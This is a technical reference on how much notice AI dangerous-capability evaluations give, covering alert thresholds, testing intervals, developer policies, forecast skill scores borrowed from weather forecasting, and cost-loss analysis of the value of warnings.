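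chance of a warning in time = 1 − exp(−kg)

If the tests show that an AI model has reached the alert threshold *t* steps after it did so, the lead time is *g* − *t*. Averaging this over the possible values of *t*, and counting late warnings as zero, gives

mean lead time = g − (1 − exp(−kg)) / k

A developer may also need a minimum of *s* steps to build safeguards. The chance of getting at least that much notice is 1 − exp(−*k*(*g* − *s*)). For an alert threshold two units below the danger threshold, the results are:

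| Sensitivity | Warned before the crossing | Warned at least one step before | Mean lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 86% | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 39% | 0.74 |

Both suites have the same two-unit margin, but the stronger one's mean lead time is twice as long. If one unit were a doubling of AISI's time horizon on cyber tasks, which takes 4.7 months, the mean lead times would be about seven months for the stronger suite and three and a half for the weaker one.

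Counting late warnings as zero makes the weaker suite look better than it is. If they count as negative, and the scale has no upper end, the mean lead time is *g* − 1/*k*. This mean is 1.5 steps for the stronger suite and zero for the weaker one, whose late warnings cancel out its early ones.

A wider margin can make up for weak tests only to a point. For a 90 percent chance of at least one step's notice, the stronger suite needs a margin of 2.2 units and the weaker one needs 5.6. With the danger threshold at level 5, a margin of 5.6 would put the alert threshold below the bottom of the scale.

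Lowering the alert threshold reduces the number of crossings that the tests miss altogether. The suite that missed 41 percent of crossings at level 5 would give no warning, early or late, in only 15 percent of cases if the alert threshold were at level 3.

To use these formulas, a developer needs a value for *k*, and nobody has published one for a real suite. Bova and colleagues say *k* is hard to estimate because evaluators usually report combined scores and would need further experiments to find out how far to trust each test. One rough method is to retest old AI models with better techniques. If the first tests fell short by two units on average, *k* is about a half.

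AISI's results at low and high token caps differ by about 2.8 doublings. If evaluators who kept to the lower cap typically fell short by that much, their sensitivity would be about 0.36 per doubling. An alert threshold two doublings below the danger threshold would then give timely warning in only about half of cases. This rough estimate comes from one comparison with a small budget, and a well-funded developer should do better.

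### False alarms

In this mathematical model, lowering the alert threshold has no downside, because Bova and colleagues assume that no AI model ever passes a test for an ability it lacks. They make this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, but acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. For example, an AI model can pass a test without having the ability if its training data contained the answers or the test has a shortcut.

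The estimate is especially vulnerable to false passes because it takes the highest level that any test shows, so a single false pass can set it. Suppose false passes occur at a rate of 0.02 per unit of the scale. An AI model whose true level is below 3 then has a 10 percent chance of a false pass between levels 5 and 10. With the alert threshold at 3, the chance of a false alarm is 13 percent. Adding tests of severe dangers would increase this chance.

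Evaluators can wait for a second test to confirm the first before raising an alert, but this lowers sensitivity and lengthens the lag. Because a pass can be false, it is also easier to dismiss a true one. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing and say it is common when a developer faces a tight deadline.

A warning can also be false even if the test result was accurate. If progress slows after an AI model reaches the alert threshold, its successors may take years to reach the dangerous capability. The lower the alert threshold, the more often the capability will fail to arrive within the period the developer named in its warning.

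### How often to test

If a developer tests at fixed intervals rather than continuously, a crossing can happen at any point between two rounds, and the next round is on average half an interval away. Testing every six months therefore adds three months to the average lag.

Testing more often can leave evaluators less time to improve the tests. Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six in October 2024 because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The change added a month and a half to the average lag, so it was worthwhile if the better tests cut the lag by more than that.

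The margin and the interval between tests should be chosen together, because both determine how much notice the tests give. If the tests are perfect, a margin that takes *m* months to use up and an interval of *i* months give between *m* − *i* and *m* months' notice. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set the two equal. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms and data, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. It would design the early warning tests so that it was confident a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level.

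This design guarantees a warning before the crossing but no minimum amount of notice. Suppose a model is slightly more than sixfold short of the critical level when the company tests it, so it narrowly fails the early warning tests. By the next round, after another sixfold increase, it will be on the verge of crossing. A model that only just passes gives the company the full margin as notice. A developer that needs a full margin's worth of time to build safeguards would have to double the margin in months, which means widening it from sixfold to 36-fold in computing power.

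### Turning a compute margin into months

If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, it grows by a factor of *G*^(*m*/12) in *m* months. Setting this equal to the margin and solving for *m* gives

months = 12 × ln(margin) / ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best-documented growth figure comes from Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which put the average from 2018 to 2024 at roughly 35-fold a year. This is the product of three estimates. The computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training run were worth another threefold. The last of these is an informal estimate, and without it the product is only about 12.

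| Yearly growth | What the figure represents | Fourfold margin lasts (months) | Sixfold margin lasts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About the growth in computing power alone | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 11.8 | Computing power and algorithms | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 35 | Those two plus later improvements | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 1,225 | Two years of 35-fold growth in one year | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The choice between the two middle rows affects whether a testing rule works. Both companies defined effective compute mainly by progress in the main training run and counted later improvements separately, in months. Because both improve a model's abilities, a sixfold margin would be used up in about six months at these rates, but effective compute as the companies defined it would take nearly nine months to grow sixfold. A developer that tested only at every sixfold increase could therefore run no tests while its model approached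 the threshold. Google DeepMind's rule about three months of fine-tuning guarded against this.

The last row represents a danger that developers test for. In 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of average progress into one. Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor and halves the time that any margin lasts. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 uses an example baseline of ninefold yearly growth, which doubling would turn into 81-fold. A sixfold margin would then last about five months instead of about ten. A developer that set its margin at the old rate would have half the notice it expected in every field that AI research can speed up.

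Another weakness of a margin in computing power is that nobody knows beforehand how much a dangerous ability will require, though a developer can measure how much more a new model used than the last one. Anthropic dropped its own margin, which was also sixfold, for this reason. Once a model has crossed the threshold, evaluators can still check the margin by running the early warning tests on an older model with a sixth of the effective compute. If the older model doesn't trigger a warning, the margin was too narrow.

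### Which rules still stand in 2026

After dropping the sixfold margin, Anthropic still required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Ideally, testing and the resulting decision would take about a month. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The policy also had a form of alert threshold for automated AI research, which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, a higher security standard by then.

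Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main fixed interval in the July 2026 version, which was still current on Anthropic's policy page in early December, is the three to six months between Risk Reports. A report may leave out anything that happened in the 30 days before publication, so a model that enters internal use just after the cut-off might not appear in one for about seven months. To limit such delays, the company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This deadline runs from the company's determination, so it does not limit the detection lag itself.

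Google DeepMind still uses an alert threshold, but in its April 2026 account of how it assesses risk, it no longer gives a sixfold figure or a fixed interval. It conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Between full assessments, staff check for such improvements after each round of fine-tuning and may run lighter versions of the early warning tests.

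A flexible schedule, unlike a fixed one, can respond to faster progress. But the release date is a poor trigger if companies keep their strongest models to themselves for long periods. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. If full assessments were tied only to release, a company in that position could keep training without ever being due for its next one. Outsiders also cannot work out how much notice an alert threshold should give if the company publishes neither its margin nor its testing interval.

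### Jumps that skip the margin

The calculations above assume that danger rises smoothly, but in practice it rises in jumps, because developers test particular models and each may be much more capable than the last. Google DeepMind estimated in 2024 that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times as large. A larger increase in effective compute could cross the entire margin between one tested model and the next.

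The formula extends to this case. Suppose that each new AI model is *J* units above the last, and that the last one before the crossing is equally likely to fall anywhere in the *J* units below the danger threshold. With an alert threshold two units below, the chances of a warning before the crossing are:

| Size of each jump (units) | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress | 98% | 63% |
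| 1 | 94% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% |
| 4 | 38% | 18% |

If each jump were four units, even perfect tests would warn in only half of cases, because half the time no model would land in the two-unit margin. Better tests help less as the jumps get larger, so the developer then has to widen the margin or make the jumps smaller.

Bova and colleagues point out that danger may also jump when general progress is steady. It may follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply, for instance when a model acquires the last of several skills that an attack requires. A margin in computing power does not protect against this, because the same sixfold increase could cover a tenth of the distance to the threshold or all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and lists this as a limitation of its case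 on misalignment.

Developers can make jumps smaller by testing partly trained versions of a model, known as checkpoints. If a training run covers four units, three evenly spaced checkpoints reduce the jumps to one unit, which in the table raises the stronger suite's chance of a timely warning from 38 to 94 percent. The real gain would be smaller because a checkpoint hasn't had the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, so tests may understate what it could do. Developers would also have little time to act on a warning unless they were willing to stop the run, because the rest of it may take only weeks.

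Bova and colleagues suggest a stronger measure for governments that expect more capable systems soon and know that tests have tended to underestimate new ones. These governments could require developers to scale up in small increments, which would allow more time for testing and safety research. The rule would limit jumps in computing power, but it would limit jumps in danger only to the extent that danger rises with computing power.

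## How forecast skill falls with the horizon

The credit a warning deserves for coming a year ahead rather than a month ahead depends partly on how fast forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. Weather centres measure this decline by scoring their forecasts separately at each horizon and plotting the results as a curve.

### Skill and the Brier score

Skill is how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline. Someone who predicts a dry day in the Sahara every morning will nearly always be right but has no skill, because anyone who knows the climate could do as well.

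The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. For each case, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all cases, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A developer that gives a 70 percent chance of a crossing scores 0.09 if the crossing happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Brier skill score then compares the forecast with the baseline:

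Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

The usual baseline in meteorology is to forecast the base rate, *o*, every time, which gives a Brier score of *o*(1 − *o*). A forecast that does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

In the invented table of 100 occasions at the start of this reference, a crossing followed 8 of the 20 warnings and 2 of the 80 silences. Suppose the developer had stated probabilities that matched these frequencies, 40 percent with each warning and 2.5 percent with each silence. The 8 hits add 0.36 each to the total squared error, the 12 false alarms 0.16 each, the 2 misses 0.95 each and the 78 correct silences almost nothing. The total is 6.75, which divided by 100 occasions gives a Brier score of 0.0675. Stating the base rate of 10 percent every time would have scored 0.09. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or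 25 percent.

### The ROC curve

To turn a probability into a warning, a developer has to choose a warning level, such as 30 percent, and warn whenever the forecast is higher. The ROC (relative operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the warning level varies. Both rates are zero if the developer never warns and 100 percent if it always warns. A forecast with no information gives a straight diagonal between these two points, and a better forecast gives a curve that rises further above it. The ROC skill score is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

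In the example, the developer states only two probabilities, so the curve has one point between the corners, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 13 percent. The ROC skill score is then the difference between the two rates, 67 percent. The next table shows what happens if the developer warns on the same 20 occasions but states more extreme probabilities.

| Stated chance with a warning | Stated chance without | Brier score | Brier skill | ROC skill |
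|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 0.0675 | 25% | 67% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 0.092 | −2% | 67% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.14 | −56% | 67% |

The ROC skill stays the same because it depends only on which cases get the higher probabilities. The Brier skill also depends on calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as forecast. In the second row, the developer forecasts 75 percent when the true frequency is 40 percent, and this overconfidence eliminates the Brier skill.

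Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives an example from spring 2002, when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was forecasting unusually high pressure patterns over the northern hemisphere. The forecasts' ROC skill score stayed above 40 percent through day 10, but their Brier skill score showed no skill beyond day 8. The scores differ because on days 9 and 10 the forecasts still gave higher probabilities when the event was more likely, but the probabilities were so far off that stating the base rate would have been at least as accurate.

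Miscalibration does not explain the whole gap between the two scores. The forecasts in the first row of the table are perfectly calibrated, and their scores still differ by 42 points. Brier skill tends to be low for rare events even when ROC skill is high. In another of Richardson's examples, heavy rain fell in about 2 percent of cases, and the Brier skill was 6 percent while the ROC skill was 65 percent.

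Forecasters can often fix poor calibration by relabelling their forecasts. If crossings follow "75 percent" forecasts 40 percent of the time, users can read 75 as 40. But learning the right label takes a long record, which AI developers do not have. For them, poor Brier skill means nobody can yet take the stated odds at face value, even if a good ROC score shows that the tests contain useful information. Richardson recommends reporting both scores.

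A developer can also inflate its ROC score by adding easy cases. Suppose it adds to the example 900 occasions when it correctly gave no warning about some remote danger. The false alarm rate falls from 13 percent to about 1 percent, and the ROC skill rises from 67 to 79 percent, although 60 percent of warnings are still false. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a modified ROC curve for tropical cyclones that uses the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false. Adding cases that correctly received no warning does not change this ratio. A score for dangerous capability evaluations should use it too.

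### From a curve to a single number

ECMWF's main score for its probability forecasts is based on the temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level. The centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results gives the probabilities. It scores them with the continuous ranked probability skill score, which Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, describes as the average Brier skill score over all temperature thresholds. Skill is high on the first day and falls as the horizon lengthens. ECMWF summarises this decline with one number, the horizon at which skill drops below 25 percent.

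By this measure, forecasts nine to ten days ahead are now as good as forecasts four to five days ahead were in the late 1990s. ECMWF reported that in 2024 the 12-month average for Europe passed 10 days for the first time. Haiden and colleagues describe it as consistently high in the following year. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved ensemble forecasts of conditions above the surface more than any other single change since 2011. In July 2025 ECMWF also introduced a machine-learning ensemble, which typically has errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based one.

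Measuring skill at each horizon lets forecasters express a gain in accuracy as extra warning time. Haiden and Chevallier report that machine learning improved rain forecasts by about 10 percent, which they equate to half a day to a day of extra notice. If a developer had a similar curve of skill against horizon for an evaluation suite, they could express the benefit of better tests as months of extra notice at the same skill.

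The 25 percent level has no special meaning. To compare ECMWF with other centres, Haiden (2024), in *ECMWF's forecast performance*, reads the same temperature score at 50 percent. For rain, Haiden and colleagues use 45 percent for one score, because skill falls to that level three to four days ahead, and 10 percent for another, to measure skill at about seven days. The choice can decide which of two systems looks better, as with these two invented suites:

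| | Skill at 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Horizon where skill falls to 25% | Horizon where skill falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 60% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 11 months | 7 months |
| Suite B | 40% | 35% | 30% | 26% | Over 24 months | 3 months |

Suite B looks much better than suite A at the 25 percent level but worse at the 40 percent level. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards should compare the suites' skill at six months directly, where suite A is better. If the developer publishes a single number, it should choose the level before seeing the results.

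Skill does not always fall evenly. ECMWF's forecasts of extreme temperatures have some skill up to five weeks ahead, but the largest drop comes between week 2 and week 2.5 (Haiden, 2026, *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*). If skill is measured at only two or three horizons, it would be easy to miss a drop like this.

### Drawing the curve for an AI evaluation

To draw such a curve for AI, a forecaster first needs capabilities with a pass mark, such as completing a simulated break-in in half of all attempts on a fixed token budget. At the start of each quarter, the forecaster reviews the latest test results and records the chance that a model will reach each capability within 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. These chances cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, since a model that passes within three months has also passed within six. Once the outcomes are known, the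 forecaster calculates a separate skill score for all the forecasts at each horizon and plots the four scores against the horizon.

The stated probability has to be an honest estimate, not a precaution. The Australian research centre CAWCR explains in its verification guide that forecasters may be justified in predicting a rare event too often when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports, but that scores based on squared errors penalise such forecasts heavily. AI developers take a similar precaution when they treat a model as dangerous because they cannot rule out that it is. They should record the probability separately from the decision to warn, so that caution does not look like bad forecasting.

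A forecast should be scored only after its whole horizon has passed. Suppose a developer makes two-year forecasts for ten capabilities in January 2026, and models reach three of them by December. The other seven forecasts stay open until January 2028. If the three were scored right away, the record would contain only capabilities that models had reached, and the forecaster who had stated the highest probabilities would get the best score.

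Developers that kept no forecasts can partly reconstruct them. ECMWF reruns its current model from past dates because its real-time record is too noisy to show trends in the skill of forecasts made several weeks ahead. An AI developer can do the same with a fixed formula that uses only the test results available on each date, much as Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of newer models from those of older ones. Human experts cannot repeat their forecasts this way because they already know what happened.

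Reconstructed forecasts can still benefit from hindsight in the data. Haiden and colleagues found that the skill of ECMWF's reruns jumped in 2020–21 mainly because the centre had begun starting them from better records of past weather. If a developer retests old models with newer scaffolding and feeds those scores into its formula, the forecasts will also look better than any it could have made at the time.

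### Choosing a fair baseline

One traditional baseline in meteorology is persistence, the assumption that current conditions will continue. For AI, this would mean that no model reaches any new capability, and almost any forecast can beat that when capabilities are rising steadily. Extrapolating the trend is a fairer baseline.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) offer such an extrapolation as a benchmark for other forecasting methods. Using cost records for 53 technologies, they picked past dates and forecast the costs after each date from only the costs before it. Their rule takes the logarithm of the latest cost and adds the average past change in log cost for each step ahead. They model progress as a random walk with drift, in which each step is a constant change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

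The growth of the error with the horizon follows from this model. Let *K* be the standard deviation of one shock. Over τ steps, the shocks add τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift. If the estimate comes from *m* past steps, its variance is *K*²/*m*, and because the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, this adds τ²*K*²/*m*:

variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

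With quarterly steps and two years of past data (*m* = 8), the typical error is about 1.1*K* at three months, 1.6*K* at six, 2.4*K* at twelve and 4*K* at twenty-four months. Uncertainty about the trend adds little at first but makes up half the error variance at two years.

The same model also gives the probability of reaching a threshold by a given date. The best AI model's time horizon on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose a threshold is two doublings above the current time horizon and *K* is 0.3 doublings. The chance that the trend reaches the threshold is close to zero within three months, 6 percent within six and 77 percent within twelve. The table compares this baseline with an invented forecast by a developer's experts, in a case where the crossing comes after ten months. The last three columns give squared errors.

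| Horizon | Trend | Experts | Crossed? | Error of "no change" | Error of trend | Error of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under 1% | 5% | No | 0 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| 6 months | 6% | 15% | No | 0 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 12 months | 77% | 60% | Yes | 1 | 0.051 | 0.160 |
| 24 months | Over 99% | 90% | Yes | 1 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

At twelve months the experts have a skill of 84 percent against "no change", but their error is three times that of the trend. One case is not enough to judge the experts. However, measuring skill against "no change" could make a whole record of mediocre forecasts look excellent.

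A more elaborate trend forecast is not necessarily harder to beat. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares extrapolating costs over time with extrapolating them over cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The data behind the trend matter more. If the baseline extrapolates the suite's own scores, a suite that contributes only that trend will have zero skill, even though nobody could have drawn the trend without it. The baseline for scoring a suite should therefore use information that exists without it, such as public benchmarks. Extrapolating the suite's own results is the right baseline for scoring the experts who interpret it.

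Using one overall base rate for every threshold causes a different problem, because it can exaggerate a forecaster's skill. Suppose half the thresholds are near and models cross 90 percent of them within a year, while the other half are remote and models cross 10 percent. A forecaster who gives 90 percent for each near threshold and 10 percent for each remote one has a Brier score of 0.09, against 0.25 for giving the overall base rate of 50 percent. The apparent skill is 64 percent, even though the forecaster knows only which thresholds are near. A trend baseline largely avoids this because it takes each threshold's distance into account.

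Skill can also change because the baseline gets better or worse. In recent winters ECMWF's forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 gained a large advantage over persistence, partly because persistence did badly. To account for this, Haiden and colleagues also compare current forecasts with those of ERA5, an older fixed system. When rain forecasts deteriorated from 2022, ERA5's did too, which suggested that the weather had become harder to predict, not that the model had got worse. A developer could likewise keep one extrapolation formula unchanged for years and compare its own forecasts with the formula's, to tell whether its forecasting had improved or progress had become easier to predict.

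### Few crossings and changing speeds

ECMWF tested its November 2024 upgrade on more than 400 ensemble forecasts, each covering the whole globe, but AI developers have only a handful of crossings. Bradley's *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* finds that it takes a few hundred pairs of forecasts and outcomes to show that a forecast of infrequent events has any skill. Ferro and Stephenson's *Extremal Dependence Indices* adds that traditional measures for yes-or-no forecasts shrink to trivial values as events become rarer, so a larger sample alone would not be enough.

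The scores are unstable. Suppose a developer forecasts whether models will cross four capability thresholds within a year, giving two of them an 80 percent chance and the other two a 20 percent chance. If models cross only the two likelier thresholds in that year, the developer's Brier skill is 84 percent. If one of those crossings comes a month late, the skill is −1 percent.

Forecasting more often adds less information than it seems to. Jarman and Smith (2012) warn that skill estimates become unreliable when a system changes slowly, because successive forecasts and outcomes resemble each other. Two-year forecasts made a month apart share 23 of their 24 months. Six years of records contain 24 separate three-month periods but only three separate two-year periods, so there is the least evidence at the long horizons where an early warning would be most valuable.

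The speed of AI progress also changes, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. AISI's estimate of the doubling time on cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7. At the faster rate, 12 months bring about as much progress as 20 months did before. If forecast errors grow with the amount of progress, a developer's best guess for its skill at forecasting 12 months ahead is now the skill it once measured at 20 months. AI that speeds up AI research could shift the curve again before there are enough outcomes to measure the change.

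Developers can still get more data by pooling. Farmer and Lafond often had only 15 or 20 data points per technology, but they could combine the errors from all 53 technologies by assuming that each one followed the same kind of random process with its own drift and volatility. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting fail. AI forecasters could similarly pool many milder milestones, such as solving half the tasks on a benchmark, to estimate how fast skill falls with the horizon.

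The pooled milestones would not be fully independent, since one new model may reach a dozen of them on the same day. A scorer should therefore count the models that produced the outcomes as well as the milestones, and show a range around each point on the curve. The curve would probably also overstate forecast skill for severe dangers, where tests may be weaker, as in Bova and colleagues' simulations.

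## What a warning is worth to the person who acts on it

Richardson points out that even a skilful forecast has value only if people use it to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Meteorologists measure that value with the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. It compares what users spend when they follow a forecast with what they would spend without one.

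### The cost-loss model

A user can protect against an event at a cost, *C*. If the event happens and the user is unprotected, they suffer a loss, *L*. In the simplest version, protection prevents the whole loss, and the user always has time to put it in place after a warning.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* |
| Do not protect | *L* | 0 |

Suppose the event has probability *p* and would cause an unprotected user a loss *L*. The expected loss without protection is *pL*, so if protection costs *C*, the user should protect when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio α. If protection costs $10 million and the loss would be $100 million, the user should protect whenever the probability is above 10 percent.

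The user's average expense over many occasions depends on the available information. Let *o* be the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate.

- With no forecast, the user can protect every time, at an average expense of *C*, or never, at an average expense of *oL*. A sensible user picks the cheaper habit, so the expense is min(*C*, *oL*).
- With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when the event is coming, and the expense is *oC*.
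- With real warnings, the user pays *C* for every hit and false alarm and loses *L* for every miss. The expense is *HoC* + *F*(1 − *o*)*C* + (1 − *H*)*oL*.

Relative value, *V*, is the saving from the real warnings as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast. Subtracting the expenses and dividing everything by *L* gives

V = [min(α, o) − F(1 − o)α + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

A value of 1 means the warnings are as useful as a perfect forecast, and 0 means they are no more useful than always acting or never acting, whichever is better. Below 0, a person does worse by following the warnings than by ignoring them.

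In an invented example, the base rate is 10 percent, and an evaluation suite has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent. On 100 occasions it produces 8 hits, 18 false alarms, 2 misses and 72 correct silences. Three users would each lose $100 million from an unprotected crossing, but they pay different amounts for protection. The middle columns give each user's total expense over the 100 occasions, in millions of dollars.

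| Cost of protecting once | α | Always protect | Never protect | Follow the warnings | Perfect forecast | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.02 | 200 | 1,000 | 252 | 20 | −0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 460 | 100 | 0.60 |
| $50 million | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 | −1.00 |

For the user who pays $2 million, the two misses alone cost as much as protecting on all 100 occasions. A user with cheap protection against a huge loss therefore does better to always protect than to follow this suite. For the user who pays $50 million, the eight hits save a net $400 million, but the 18 false alarms cost $900 million, so this user does better never to protect. ECMWF likewise advises users to either always or never protect, whichever is cheaper, when *V* is negative.

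### Why the value peaks at the base rate

The formula becomes easier to read when it is split at the base rate:

if α is at most o: V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o / (1 − o)] × [(1 − α) / α]

if α is at least o: V = H − F × [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − o) / o]

*V* rises with α in the upper line, because misses matter less as the loss shrinks relative to the cost, and falls as α rises in the lower line, because false alarms matter more. The two lines meet at α = *o*, where the bracketed terms cancel and *V* equals *H* − *F*, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example.

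A user at the peak, where α equals the base rate, gains the most from a forecast. Always protecting and never protecting cost this user the same on average, so knowing the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them. The further α is from the base rate, the better one of these two policies does without a forecast.

The warnings are useful only to users whose decisions they can change. In the example, a crossing follows 31 percent of warnings (8 of 26) and 2.7 percent of silences (2 of 74), so a user with a ratio between those figures should protect after a warning but not after a silence. The warnings don't change the decision of a user with a ratio of 0.02, who should protect even after a silence, or of a user with a ratio of 0.5, who should not protect even after a warning.

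### The same tests with different alert thresholds

A developer can trade misses against false alarms by moving the alert threshold. The next table shows one invented suite at three threshold settings, again with a base rate of 10 percent.

| Alert threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *V* at α = 0.02 | *V* at α = 0.1 | *V* at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.45 | −3.55 |
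| Middle | 80% | 20% | −0.29 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| High | 40% | 2% | −2.29 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Each of the three settings is best for a different user, and none is worth following for all of them. Richardson found the same with real forecasts of light rain five days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast gave no benefit to users with ratios below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act when the probability exceeded their own ratio. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reaches the same conclusion and calls access to probabilities "absolutely critical" for users.

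A developer that announces only that a model has reached an alert threshold has in effect chosen a cost-loss ratio for everyone who hears the announcement. If it also published the probability of a crossing within, say, six months, other users could apply their own ratios. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which is hard to establish with so few crossings.

A low alert threshold may also lose value over time. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the cost-loss model with a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. Suppose the users in the example for whom the warnings have the highest value lose enough trust that they act on only half the warnings, chosen at random. Their effective hit rate falls to 40 percent and their false alarm rate to 10 percent, so the value of the warnings halves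 from 0.6 to 0.3.

### What a skill score says about value

In the cost-loss model, the Brier skill score equals the total value of a forecast to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided each acts at the right probability. Few of these users would benefit from a forecast of a rare event. In the example with a base rate of 10 percent, more than 70 percent of them would get nothing. The Brier skill is only 17 percent, although the best-placed user gets 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast.

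The gap widens for rarer events. In Richardson's heavy-rain example, the best-placed user got about 60 percent of the value of a perfect forecast, even though the Brier skill was only 6 percent, a score that on its own would make the forecasts look nearly worthless.

Real users are not spread evenly. Richardson collected the few ratios that researchers had measured:

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
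|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Protecting drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

All of these are in the bottom eighth of the range, where forecasts of rare events have most of their value. Richardson therefore suggests reading the Brier skill score as a lower bound on a forecast's value and the ROC skill score as an upper bound. He also found that, for a rare event, running the weather model several hundred times instead of about 50 could help users with low ratios a good deal while barely changing the Brier score. A better test of a rare, severe capability could likewise be worth more than you would infer from its Brier score.

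Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, tested whether forecasts with more skill also have more value outside meteorology. They imagined a health official who decides each autumn whether to prepare for a severe influenza season, and they scored several forecasting models on seasons from the 2010s. The models' ranking by value had no clear relation to their original ranking by a standard accuracy score. Averaged over nearly all cost-loss ratios, the best model had a value of 0.47 and the worst −2.60.

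Part of the reason is that standard scores treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Suppose one forecast overstates the danger and another understates it by the same amount, and only the user of the higher forecast prepares. That user pays *C*, while the other loses *pL* on average. The higher forecast is better whenever α is below the true probability, even though both have the same accuracy score.

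The influenza results rest on very few cases. The best model's forecast chance of a severe season was 54.5 percent in the one scored year that had one, and at most 38.5 percent in the other years. An official with a ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only in the severe year and got a perfect value of 1. If that year's forecast had been 49 percent, the same official would never have prepared, and the value would have been zero. A developer's value scores would probably be just as sensitive to small changes in a forecast if it had only two or three crossings on record.

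### A government

For a warning about AI, *L* is the expected harm from a model that has crossed the danger threshold without stronger safeguards in place, because crossing the threshold does no harm by itself.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this harm for one threat, a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps plan an attack. He estimates the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year. He puts the expected damage at around $100 billion a year (range $10 billion to $1 trillion).

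Suppose a government could prevent this damage with measures costing $2 billion a year (an invented figure), and that it can use the suite from the first example.

| Expected loss per year | α | *V* | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2 | 0.35 | Follow the warnings |
| $100 billion | 0.02 | −0.29 | Always protect |
| $1 trillion | 0.002 | About −10 | Always protect |

Whether the government should pay attention to the suite at all depends on where the loss falls within Righetti's range. More research on the loss could therefore be worth more to the government than better tests.

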